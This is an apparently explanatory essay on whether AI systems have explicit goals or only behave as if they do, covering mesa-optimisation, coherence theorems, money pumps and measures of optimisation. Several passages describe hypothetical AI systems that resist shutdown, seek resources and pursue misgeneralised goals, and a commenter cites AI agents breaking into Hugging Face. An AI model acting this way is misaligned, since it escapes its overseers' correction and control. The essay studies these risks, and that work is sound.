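# Explicit and implicit utility functions: telling systems that pursue a goal from systems that only produce an outcome

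## What is the difference between having an objective and behaving as if one had it?

In decision theory, economics and artificial intelligence, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for the outcomes ranked better. Writers apply the idea to two different kinds of system that can look the same from outside. Some systems contain an objective and use it to choose their actions. Others reliably bring about an outcome without containing an objective, and an observer fits a utility function to their behaviour afterwards.

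A conventional chess program has an explicit objective, given by a scoring rule in its code. Before moving, it generates the legal moves and the likely replies, scores each position they lead to, and plays the move with the best score. A programmer can find the scoring rule and rewrite it, and the program will then pursue a different objective.

An animal's habits of feeding, mating and nesting can raise the number of its descendants without the animal having that as an objective. It has those habits because ancestors with them left more offspring than ancestors without them, but nothing in the animal counts descendants or compares actions by how many they would yield. The anthropologist Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, argued that fitness maximising in humans, unlike having five fingers on each hand, is "not instantiated anywhere in the design". On this account, a general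 inner rule to rear as many offspring as possible would resemble a chess program consisting only of the rule "win", which gives no help in choosing a move. Animals instead have a large collection of specific mechanisms, such as a taste for sugar, each of which helped in the past.

### Utility, expected utility and policy

Actions seldom lead to a single certain outcome, so a system that chooses by a utility function usually needs a way to handle chance. The standard way is to calculate each action's expected utility, Σ pᵢ·u(xᵢ), by multiplying the utility u(xᵢ) of each possible outcome xᵢ by its probability pᵢ and adding up the results. The survey *Rationality in Economics* traces this idea to Gabriel Cramer in 1728 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. Most earlier writers had apparently considered only expected wealth.

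Suppose a chess program assigns a utility of 1 to a win, 0.5 to a draw and 0 to a loss, and is comparing two moves. It estimates that a sharp sacrifice will win 50% of the time, draw 10% and lose 40%, and that a quiet exchange of queens will win 20% of the time, draw 75% and lose 5%.

- Sacrifice: 0.50 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.55
- Exchange: 0.20 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.575

The program exchanges queens. Now suppose it is the last round of a tournament and only a win is useful, so the programmer lowers the utility of a draw to 0. The sacrifice then scores 0.50 and the exchange 0.20, so the program sacrifices. Its behaviour changes because one number in its objective changed, while its estimates of the game stayed the same.

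A policy is a rule that gives a system's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. The definition covers any way of arriving at the action, including a calculation like the one above, a printed table of moves, or a set of reflexes. Much of the difficulty in this subject arises because an observer sees actions and can work out the policy from enough of them, but whether the system has an objective depends on what produces the policy.

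### The billiard player

Economists met this difficulty early, and many accepted it. In 1948 Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage used expected utility to explain why the same person may both buy insurance and gamble. They expected the objection that nobody consults a utility curve before buying a lottery ticket. In a reply that Starmer (2004) quotes at length in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, they explained their hypothesis as the claim that in a certain class of decisions people choose *as if* they had worked out the expected utility of each option from the true odds and taken the best, whether or not they consciously calculate. They held that only the accuracy of its predictions counts for or against the hypothesis.

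Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, popularized an earlier example of an expert billiard player. One could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he knew the equations for the balls' paths, judged the angles exactly by eye and did rapid calculations before each stroke. One need not believe that he does any of this, and he may say that he "just figures it out". The prediction works because a player who could not somehow reach much the same result would not be an expert.

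Friedman extended the treatment to things with no mind. The leaves on a tree sit roughly as if each one sought the most sunlight it could get, given the position of its neighbours. That statement summarises a long list of rules, such as so many leaves on the south side in an open field and a different spread on a northern slope. An *implicit objective* is a utility function that an observer can fit to a system's behaviour, whether or not anything inside the system represents it. It is probably most useful to understand it in the same way, as a compressed description of what the system does.

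The compression can fail, so an as-if claim has content. Starmer's main counterexample is a pair of choices known as the Allais paradox. In the first choice, option A pays $500,000 for certain, while option B pays $2.5 million with probability 0.10, $500,000 with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. In the second, option C pays $500,000 with probability 0.11 and otherwise nothing, while option D pays $2.5 million with probability 0.10 and otherwise nothing. Many people take A and then D. Write the utilities of the three payoffs as u(2.5m), u(500k) and u(0). Preferring A to B requires

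0.11·u(500k) > 0.10·u(2.5m) + 0.01·u(0),

and preferring D to C requires exactly the reverse inequality. No assignment of utilities to those sums of money can satisfy both. Savage himself chose this way when he first met the problem, and afterwards decided that he had made a mistake. The test has force, however, only because it fixes in advance what counts as an outcome. An observer who may add regret or disappointment to the list of outcomes can restore the fit, and with enough freedom of that sort any behaviour whatever fits some utility function.

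To say that a system behaves as if it had an objective is to say that its behaviour matches a formula over some range of situations. This leaves open what produces the match, which Friedman thought a virtue, and how far the range extends. Friedman admitted that he did not know in which circumstances the leaf hypothesis would hold or how to define them. He compared it to the formula for falling bodies in a vacuum, which works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather. The limits can be found by trial, but knowing the mechanism helps a good deal. Friedman found it more attractive to explain the arrangement of the leaves by the fact that sunlight makes leaves grow, because that hypothesis belongs to a more general theory with more implications to check.

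### Executing adaptations

Selection can make a system with no objective behave much as if it had one, as Friedman argued about business firms. A firm might set its prices by habit, by chance or in any other way. If it happens to act as though it were maximising returns, it prospers and grows; otherwise it tends to lose resources. After a while, most of the surviving firms look like maximisers, however they make their decisions.

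Biologists have argued about how to interpret the same pattern in organisms. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) compared colleagues who interpret behaviour as fitness maximisation with economists who interpret it as rational utility maximisation. They argued that a match between behaviour and fitness explains nothing by itself and needs its own explanation. They explained it by adaptations, the mechanisms that selection built under past conditions. An organism runs these mechanisms whatever its surroundings, so its behaviour promotes fitness today only to the extent that current conditions resemble past ones. They summarised this view by saying that organisms are better thought of as "adaptation-executers" than as fitness maximisers, a summary quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*.

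The two readings make different predictions once conditions change. In the wiki's example, if human taste aimed at fitness, people whose diet had too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Symons cites fieldwork among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest, to whom tobacco and cannabis had come only recently. Some smokers would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day for a supply that lasted twelve hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and poorer men were less likely to obtain wives. A researcher who assumes that people maximise fitness has to look for a hidden benefit, while one who assumes that they execute adaptations has no reason to expect smoking to be adaptive and can ask which brain mechanisms the drugs act on.

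Organisms can have objectives. Tooby and Cosmides note that some psychological structures do regulate behaviour to bring about an internally represented state of the world. The smoker on the path to the village presumably has such a state in mind, that of having tobacco, but he has no objective about descendants. Tooby and Cosmides warn against mistaking the "goal" of the evolutionary process for the goal of the organism.

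### Three meanings of "objective"

It is easy to make the same mistake in machine learning by assuming that a neural network's goal is the measure of performance used to train it. Programmers choose that measure, but they do not write the network's behaviour by hand. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, in whatever direction improves the measure. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three meanings of "objective" in this context.

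The *base objective* is the criterion by which training selects among possible systems. Its rough counterpart in biology is reproductive fitness. The base objective belongs to the selection process, and the system's actions no longer depend on it directly once training stops. It may also differ from what the designers want, since they may have chosen a poor measure.

The *mesa-objective* is the criterion that a trained system itself uses to choose among possible outputs, if it uses one at all. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a system that does this by internal search a mesa-optimiser. The broader term *explicit objective* is more convenient for most purposes. It means a part of a system that represents what is to be achieved and that the system uses to choose its actions. A chess program has an explicit objective whether a programmer wrote it or training produced it.

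The *behavioural objective* is the one an observer infers from what the system does. Hubinger and colleagues define it through inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that work backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would make the behaviour optimal. It is an implicit objective in the sense above, and everything has one. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because its designer found a way to do so, and the cap itself runs no search. An observer could still give the cap the objective "behave like a bottle cap", which would always fit but would be uninformative.

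A maze example from the same paper shows how the three can differ. A designer trains a system to reach the door of each maze and rewards it only for that. Reaching doors is therefore the base objective. In every training maze the door happens to be red, so an observer could explain the system's behaviour equally well as "reach doors" or "reach red things". In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the system may go to the door or to the red objects. If it goes to the red objects, the observer can drop the first hypothesis. This makes the behavioural objective more precise but does not settle whether the system has an explicit one. The system may represent red things as something to be reached and work out routes to them, or it may merely have a habit of turning towards red.

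The chess program, which seemed the simplest case, also needs all three. Its designers want it to win. The program computes a score, perhaps from the pieces left on the board and the safety of the king, because it cannot usually look ahead to the end of the game. A spectator sees something that plays to win. Usually nobody has to distinguish these. But if taking material loses the game just beyond the point where the program stops looking ahead, the program takes it anyway. That move can be predicted from the computed score but not from the spectator's description.

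### Why AI safety depends on the distinction

The classic arguments about dangerous maximisers reason from a goal to behaviour. Rohin Shah's essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) sets out a common version, in which very intelligent systems will make long-term plans to achieve their goals and will work against people if those goals are even slightly wrong. For instance, a robot that has to fetch coffee will resist being switched off, because it could not then fetch the coffee. The argument derives this prediction from the goal rather than from observing the robot, which may never have been in that situation. For a system that plans by an explicit objective and knows about the off switch, the inference is at least reasonable. But if an observer fitted the description "fetches coffee" to a system after watching it fetch coffee, the description may stop applying in the new situation,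 as the vacuum formula does with the feather. It therefore matters which systems have the kind of goal that supports this inference.

The essay illustrates the difference with two players of tic-tac-toe. One reads the rules and searches the possible continuations for the best move, while the other looks up its move in a complete table. They play identically under the ordinary rules. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the first player still plays perfectly, but the second loses to almost anyone. This happens because the first player takes the rules as an input. If the old winning condition were fixed inside it, it would keep pursuing three in a row, and a complete table could match it move for move because the game is so small. An explicit objective therefore makes a difference to behaviour only under certain changes, and an observer has to know which changes to try.

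Attempts to tell the two kinds of system apart use either behavioural or structural tests. Behavioural tests ignore the system's internals and assess how well a goal explains its actions, especially when circumstances change or something gets in its way. The essay on tic-tac-toe leans towards this approach, since it describes a goal-directed system as one whose behaviour in new situations an observer can predict from the goal. Structural tests examine the internals for a represented objective and a procedure that uses it. Hubinger and colleagues favour this approach, because they hold that whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs rather than on its inputs and outputs.

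## Can any behaviour be described as maximising a utility function?

A behavioural test is informative only if a system can fail it. The Allais choices fail the test of expected utility only if outcomes are sums of money. If an outcome can be a whole world-history, meaning everything that happens over time, including the system's own actions, some utility function fits every pattern of behaviour. Much of the argument about whether advanced AI must behave like a utility maximiser depends on what counts as an outcome.

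### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Expected utility got its modern foundation in the 1940s, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They did not begin with utilities. They began with preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and asked when numbers could represent those preferences. Four conditions are enough:

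- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the system prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.
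- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the remaining 70% brings the same thing in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage above zero.

The theorem is that preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a function u over outcomes such that the system prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Only the zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. People who choose A and then D in the Allais problem violate independence. The options in each pair share a 0.89 chance of the same result ($500,000 in the first pair, nothing in the second), and independence requires that this shared part make no difference to the choice.

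Rohin Shah, the AI safety researcher who wrote the essay on tic-tac-toe, reads the theorem as a result about how compactly a system's choices can be described. Suppose a system chooses among 10 outcomes. A full record of its choices needs an entry for every pair, or 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the 10 outcomes holds the same information. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, so no table could list the choice between every two of them. But if the choices meet the four conditions, 10 numbers, one for each outcome, are enough to work out all of them.

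The theorem doesn't restrict the values of the 10 numbers. Shah illustrates this with a deterministic universe in which an AI system can predict everything perfectly. The system would have no use for probabilities, so the conditions about lotteries would have almost nothing to apply to, leaving little more than transitivity. Yet a system that was dangerous in our universe would presumably be dangerous in that one too, and nobody thinks that transitivity alone leads to an AI takeover.

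### The money pump

The theorem describes systems that meet its conditions, but it gives no reason to expect real systems to meet them. That reason has to come from a coherence argument, which is meant to show that a system will accept avoidable losses if it does not act as an expected-utility maximiser. The best-known such argument is the money pump.

Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, each time strongly enough to pay one cent for the fruit it prefers. It starts with an apple. A trader offers a cherry for the apple and a cent, and the system accepts. It then trades the cherry and a cent for a banana, and the banana and a cent for an apple. The system has an apple again but is three cents poorer, and a dollar would cover 33 such cycles.

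AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) goes through a similar circuit and adds the easily overlooked premise that the system prefers any fruit to nothing. If money buys fruit, then losing three cents means losing some fruit for nothing, which leaves the system worse off by its own preferences. Without such a premise, the system has only made three trades that it liked.

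Eliezer Yudkowsky has done most to bring these arguments into AI safety. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2019) describes a traveller who ranks cities in a circle and so wastes a lot of time on taxi rides between them. He notes that consistency does not settle which city is best. Three pizza toppings can be ranked consistently in six ways, and any of the six would stop a customer from paying for a series of swaps that ends with the original topping. Yudkowsky treats the money pump as one of many results that point towards the same requirements on a system's preferences, whatever those preferences are.

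### A utility function for a twitching robot

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, argued that we can't infer that a system is dangerous from the fact that it looks like an expected-utility maximiser, because everything looks like a maximiser of some utility function. Many readers had drawn that inference from coherence arguments. They reasoned that if people could spot an incoherence in a superintelligent system, the system could spot it too, so powerful systems should look coherent to us. Such systems should therefore look like expected-utility maximisers, which these readers took to be dangerous. Shah accepted that powerful systems would look like maximisers, but gave a three-step proof that everything else does too.

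1. Take the system's whole policy as given, so that for every history h up to the present we know which action it takes next.
2. Define a utility function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.
3. Add up the utility over time. The actual policy earns 1 at every step, and any policy that departs from it earns less, so the actual policy maximises U.

A robot might do nothing but twitch because its motors follow a stored list of random numbers. We can define a utility function U that gives one point for each twitch that matches the list. If the list makes the robot twitch left, right, right in its first three seconds, that sequence scores 3, while left, right, left would score 2 because the last twitch departs from the list. The robot always follows the list, so it maximises U perfectly. We can construct a utility function in the same way for a thermostat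 or a rock.

The recipe needs a small change if a run can end early, because a wrong twitch that kept the robot going for longer might lose one point now and gain several later. The actual policy would then no longer be the best one. To prevent this, U can give 0 at every step from the first departure from that policy onwards. A simpler version scores whole world-histories instead of steps, assigning 1 to every complete history in which the system always acts as it actually does, and 0 to the rest.

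A second robot might twitch just as much because it is trying to maximise its lifetime number of twitches. This robot has a reason to guard its battery and, if it is capable enough, to stockpile spare parts and keep people away from its off switch. The robot with the list has no such reason. If it breaks down, an observer can still describe it as maximising a utility function, one that assigns 1 to breaking down at that time. Both robots maximise some utility function, but only the one that is trying to twitch is a cause for worry.

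Shah's other examples include a system that always picks the action whose name begins with the letter "A". It too maximises a utility function and does not look goal-directed. There is also no particular way to exploit such systems, since it is hard to say what would count as a loss for them. Shah answered the objection that they are too stupid to matter by describing a system that contains an excellent predictor of the world whose output never affects what the system does. That system would be intelligent in a reasonable sense without pursuing anything. Shah agreed that nobody would build it, but that is a fact about the people who build AI systems and does not follow from the mathematics.

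Shah makes an exception for systems that maximise a utility function they explicitly represent, and would expect them to behave in a goal-directed way most of the time. Such a function has to be relatively simple, and simple functions seem particularly likely to produce goal-directed behaviour. The function fitted to the twitching robot, by contrast, is about as long as the robot's list of random numbers. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, judged Shah's argument technically sound but thought it missed a connection between coherence and goals, which description length might supply.

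### What counts as an outcome

Philosophers had met the same difficulty in the theory of human rationality. John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) describes a man called Maurice. He chooses a visit to Rome over mountaineering in the Alps because mountaineering frightens him. He chooses staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home.

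Maurice prefers home to Rome, Rome to the Alps, and the Alps to home, so his preferences seem to run in a circle. He can reply that staying at home after turning down the Alps is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, because only the first is cowardly. With four outcomes instead of three, his ranking is consistent: home without cowardice, then Rome, then the Alps, then home with cowardice. Philosophers call this move fine individuation. Broome allowed it only where the difference between two outcomes makes it rational to prefer one of them. Without some such limit, any preferences could be made to satisfy the consistency conditions, but applying the limit requires a judgement about which differences justify a preference, and the theorem doesn't supply one.

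James Dreier argued in *Rational Preference* (1996) that behaviour alone cannot show that someone's preferences are intransitive. Suppose a woman chooses X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday and Z over X on Wednesday. The Y she turned down on Monday was available at a different time and alongside a different alternative from the Y she took on Tuesday, so the two need not be the same option. Dreier proposed asking people whether they were drawing such distinctions and calling them inconsistent if they were not. This test depends on how people understand their options as well as on what they choose. To apply it to a robot, an observer would have to find out how the robot distinguishes its options, from its answers if it can give any or from its internals.

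The money pump has force again once we limit what utility can depend on. Suppose the system's utility depends only on the fruit it ends up with and the number of cents m it has left, and suppose more money is always better. To accept the three trades, it must satisfy

u(cherry, m − 1) > u(apple, m),

u(banana, m − 2) > u(cherry, m − 1),

u(apple, m − 3) > u(banana, m − 2).

Together these give u(apple, m − 3) > u(apple, m), so the system would rather have its apple with three cents less. That contradicts the assumption that more money is better. An observer who sees a system complete the circuit can therefore reject every utility function of this restricted kind. This conclusion depends entirely on the two restrictions, which are both claims about what the system cares about.

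It is hard to find a restriction on utility functions that rules out some behaviour without ruling out reasonable preferences. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. Judged by the final state alone, the airline has pumped money out of this person, who is back where they started and poorer. But people often want exactly that sequence of events, and a theory that treated all such trips as irrational would be useless. Utility functions over final states therefore leave out much of what people and machines might want. Utility functions over complete world-histories can include these preferences, but they are so permissive that any behaviour maximises one of them.

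The missing assumptions are often easy to supply for a particular system. A bacterium such as *E. coli* has limited energy when searching for food, and biologists have good grounds for assuming that it should not waste any. They can then use a coherence argument to make testable predictions about how it swims. Shah accepts such uses, but objects to arguing from coherence when the only assumption about a system is that it is intelligent.

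Abel and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, obtained exact results for a restriction that is common in machine learning. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from numerical rewards. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current situation and action (and perhaps the situation that follows), with no memory of what came before. Suppose a system moves back and forth between two rooms, each with a red button and a green button, and presses one button on every visit. We want it to press different colours in the two rooms and do not mind which colour goes with which room. Write r₁ for the reward in the first room and r₂ for the reward in the second. Both acceptable policies, with totals

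r₁(red) + r₂(green) and r₁(green) + r₂(red),

must beat both unacceptable ones, with totals

r₁(red) + r₂(red) and r₁(green) + r₂(green).

But the two acceptable totals together add the same four numbers as the two unacceptable totals, so the acceptable totals cannot both be larger than the unacceptable ones, and no Markov reward expresses this task. A reward that may depend on the previous press can express it by giving 1 whenever the colour changes.

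Abel and colleagues considered three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of the paths a system might take. For each one, they proved that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. They also gave efficient procedures that either construct a suitable reward for a finite environment or show that none exists. Shah's construction still works for any single policy that looks only at the current situation, since a Markov reward can give a reward of 1 for whatever that policy does in each situation. But a Markov reward sometimes cannot express a task that several different policies would satisfy equally well.

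### Coherence as a pressure

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, accepted Shah's central argument in a later review but doubted that it addressed Yudkowsky's actual claim. Kosoy took Yudkowsky to mean that if a system is goal-directed, it must be an expected-utility maximiser, so expected utility is the right mathematics for studying it. Kosoy agreed that this is of little use by itself, because the class of maximisers is so wide, and concluded that researchers should look for better assumptions than those of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

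Kosoy also disputed the suggestion that people could avoid the problem by building systems without goals. Protecting the world from a dangerous AI might require elaborate long-term plans, and producing such plans is close to what goal-directed behaviour means. Shah gave the counterexample of Google Maps, which plans routes without trying to acquire anything. Kosoy answered that Google Maps works entirely inside a model that its designers gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system has to build its own model of the world, and any sufficiently good model will imply that resources are useful. That seems right, but a system may represent the fact that resources are useful without acting on it, as with the unused predictor in Shah's example.

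Grace (2021) argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that although Shah had shown that coherence makes no behaviour impossible, it could still make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others, which is what matters for forecasting. Grace described three ways this might happen. A system may notice and correct its own incoherence, the designers or the training process may favour coherent systems, or coherent systems may outcompete incoherent ones.

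Grace's other objection is that a system can look coherent without being coherent. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat. The other can't agree where to go, because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars stay still for now, but the second will probably drive off once the quarrel is over. Similarly, a twitching creature may have conflicting urges. An observer can explain its behaviour with a utility function that favours twitching, but the conflict remains. If the creature can detect and resolve the conflict, its behaviour will change.

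A more realistic case is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6, a dollar more than at first, for a membership whose morning classes they can't attend. The program may have wanted this sequence of deals. But if it prefers better memberships and lower prices, and only weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, its own preferences give it a reason to weigh them consistently.

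Grace guessed that more coherence would probably mean more goal-directedness. Suppose a creature is willing to trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. As it becomes more coherent, it will more likely settle on exactly twelve than start wanting some intricate sequence of balls. It then cares about roughly the same things but wastes less. Similarly, a company that replaces its chief executive every few weeks, each with a different strategy, gets less done than one that sticks to any one of those strategies.

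Nobody knows how strong the pressure to become coherent is. AI Impacts lists rough conditions for a system to correct itself. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be buried in the logical relations among all its preferences, and to change those preferences. The likely loss must be large enough to be worth attention. The system must also respond by becoming coherent, rather than concluding that losing money is fine because each trade was good. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and, as Grace notes, still fail the Allais test.

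Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, raised what seems to me the hardest problem for this account in a comment on Grace's essay.

The account depends on preferences that exist inside a system separately from its behaviour, and Grace does not say what those are. Grace comes closest in a footnote, which suggests that an internal feature counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, but this again defines preferences by behaviour. Ngo compared utility to the health points of a video-game character, who dies when the points reach zero. One can prove theorems about health points, and they are related to health, but trying to maximise them would not help a surgeon design an artificial liver. Grace's two cars show that internal conflict can be real and can matter, but not how an observer could recognise it in a neural network.

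In reply to Grace, Shah agreed that coherence arguments may well explain how a weakly goal-directed system becomes strongly goal-directed, but objected to the earlier step from being intelligent to having goals at all. An expert system, which answers questions from a large store of hand-written rules, might in principle become extremely capable without having any goals. Grace largely agreed, and suggested that the pressure to become more goal-directed probably disappears for systems with no goals.

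### Avoiding losses without maximising

Even a system with real preferences may be able to avoid sure losses without maximising expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to the phrase "coherence theorem". The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a theorem, but it is not about losses. Money-pump arguments do concern losses, but Thornley points out that their conclusions depend on substantive assumptions that may be false.

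Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose a system has no preference between an apple and a book, and that adding a cent to the apple does not change this. The system has no ranking of apples against books. If it were indifferent between them, the extra cent would make it prefer the apple. Such a system can be money-pumped in two steps. It starts with an apple and a cent, and may swap them for the book because it does not prefer what it has. For the same reason, it may then swap the book for an apple without the cent, which leaves it a cent worse off than when it started.

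The system incurs the loss only if it ignores its first choice when making the second. It could instead follow a rule to refuse any option worse than one it has already turned down. After trading the apple and the cent for the book, it would then keep the book rather than accept the apple alone. Its preferences would still be incomplete, so no utility function over fruit, books and cents would represent them, but it would avoid the loss. Adam Bales reached a related conclusion in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), which rejects the argument that advanced AI must act as if it maximised expected utility to avoid exploitation.

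One answer to Thornley is that a system with this rule looks like a maximiser from outside. In a single run of the example, its choices fit a ranking with the book at least as high as the apple and the cent, and the plain apple at the bottom. But on another day the same system might keep the apple and the cent when the trader offers the book for them, even with an extra cent added, and also refuse to give up the book for the apple and the cent. An observer who wanted one fixed utility function for all these occasions would have to let it depend on the history of past offers, which brings back the permissiveness of Shah's construction. The system's designers, however, could describe it simply by its partial ranking and its rule.

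### Where preferences over outcomes come from

The dispute resumed in 2026 in the comments under Shah's essay, where one commenter argued that Shah had missed the point of the money pump. In the commenter's view, it had always been partly a claim about how minds come into being. Almost any reinforcement learning environment scores a system on later outcomes, and strategies that run in circles score worse. Natural selection affects organisms in much the same way, which is why animals in daily life behave roughly as if they ranked what they want. A system could in theory have an overwhelming preference for histories in which it trades fruit in a circle, but training would remove that preference. The commenter cited the AI agents that broke into the platform Hugging Face in July 2026, arguing that they could hardly have done so with arbitrary preferences over histories.

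A second commenter replied that this was a good argument for a premise that Shah had said was missing. The case for danger has two parts. The first, which needs its own justification, is that the system cares about outcomes. The second is that a highly competent system that cares about outcomes will seek resources and resist interference. The second part doesn't apply without the first, since a system might want to avoid all foresight and act at random, and if it were perfectly competent it would do so. Training on outcomes is one way to make the first part true, and developers already train systems this way, especially on tasks where a program can check the answer. The second commenter expected future powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem guarantees that it will, which might be useful to people trying to design safer systems.

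One critic called the title of Shah's essay false and said it had misled many people, although the underlying argument was valid as far as it went. Shah had conceded that systems built to maximise reward raise the familiar worries, and current training comes close to building such systems. The defence of the title was that coherence arguments usually start with a system that skilfully satisfies its own preferences, whatever they are, and this implies nothing about outcomes. If one redefines coherence as effectiveness in bringing about future outcomes, goal-directedness follows, but largely because the new definition already includes it.

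By this stage the two sides differed less about what to expect from AI than about the reasons for expecting it. If the expectation is based on training, it is an empirical claim and is subject to the uncertainties of training. Grading by outcomes does penalise a system that goes round in circles during training, but it does so whether the circles come from an odd preference or a bad habit. Like natural selection, it also rewards success whether the system represents the outcome or has only acquired habits that lead to it. An argument from training therefore has to show that the system will keep bringing about the outcome when conditions change and its old habits no longer lead there.

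## Does persistence under disturbance mark out an optimiser?

If someone kicks a ball around a field every morning and finds it in the same small hole every evening, they will soon suspect that something is putting it there, because it could have ended up almost anywhere. Several definitions of optimisation start from this kind of evidence, which an observer can collect without looking inside the system. The earliest depends only on how unlikely the outcome is, while later ones also depend on what happens when someone interferes.

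### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure that needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way of saying how large a share of them any group makes up. For a finite list, the observer can simply count. The observer takes the outcome that actually occurred and counts how many possible outcomes rank at least as high:

optimisation power = log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one reached).

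Suppose the field has 1,024 squares, and a robot is trying to get the ball as close as possible to the hole. If the ball ends up in the best square, only 1 outcome in 1,024 is at least as good, and the power is 10 bits because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If it ends up in the fourth-best square, 4 outcomes in 1,024 are at least as good, and the power is 8 bits. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good.

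Counting all squares equally assumes that the ball would be equally likely to stop in any of them if the robot did nothing. If the field slopes so that half of all balls roll into the hole unaided, getting one there counts as only 1 bit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several proposed measures, makes this assumption explicit as a "default distribution", which is what one would expect if the system did nothing or took some default action. The observer chooses the default, and that choice can greatly change the number of bits.

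The ranking causes the same trouble as the utility function fitted to the twitching robot. If a coin lands in some random-looking sequence over 30 flips, a ranking that puts exactly that sequence first gives the coin 30 bits of optimisation power. Yudkowsky's answer is that we should attribute a goal only if doing so shortens the total description of what happens. Here it doesn't, because specifying the sequence that was supposedly the goal takes 30 bits. There must also be no better description that makes the goal unnecessary. If a coin always lands heads, saying so is enough to describe its behaviour, and we don't need to attribute a goal to it.

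On this account, it is useful to describe a system as having a goal when an observer can predict a narrow final outcome, even after interfering, but cannot predict the steps in between. The usefulness of the description therefore depends partly on the observer. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human being as we predict the moving parts of a machine, without needing to mention goals.

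A high score is also not always evidence of an optimiser. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined knowing in advance that any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome would then be evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would produce an outcome at least as good only once in 1,024 tries.

### The bottle cap and the liver

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, published two counterexamples to definitions of this general kind. They apply to the idea that a system optimises a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or behaved at random.

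One counterexample is the bottle cap, which the researcher Abram Demski came up with in conversation. If an open bottle held just ten water molecules, each with an even chance of escaping, the chance that all ten would stay inside would be 1 in 1,024. A cap that keeps them in therefore scores 10 bits, and a cap on a real bottle scores vastly more, yet the cap is only a rigid piece of plastic. The example refutes the claim that anything that makes an unlikely outcome likely is an optimiser. It does not refute Yudkowsky's full account, because we can already predict what the cap does from its shape and rigidity, which leaves nothing for a goal to explain.

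The other counterexample, a human liver, is harder to dismiss in that way because nobody has a short mechanical description of a liver. If a man's liver stopped working, he would soon be unable to earn money, and his bank balance would fall. It is also hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make him much richer. By the simple definition, then, the liver optimises his bank balance, which is absurd. The example shows that even a complicated part can be needed for an outcome without aiming at it.

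### Systems that return to a target

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) responds to both cases by classifying whole systems instead of objects. Flint's *optimising system* includes both whatever does the work and whatever it works on. The system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. The target set is close to what dynamical systems theory calls an attractor.

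A building site with its builders and materials is an optimising system, because if someone pulls down a few walls during the night, the builders put them up again the next day. A satellite in orbit is not an optimising system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. The capped bottle of water isn't one either. The water starts and stays inside, so the target is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in.

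Flint grades optimising systems in three ways. Robustness is the number of different ways in which one can disturb the system, and how severely, before it stops heading for the target. Duality is the extent to which one can divide it into a part that optimises and a part that gets optimised. Retargetability is the possibility of giving the system a different target by a microscopic change, while leaving it as good at reaching targets as before. (The last of these also figures in theorems about which decision-makers tend to seek power.)

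### Computing the square root of two

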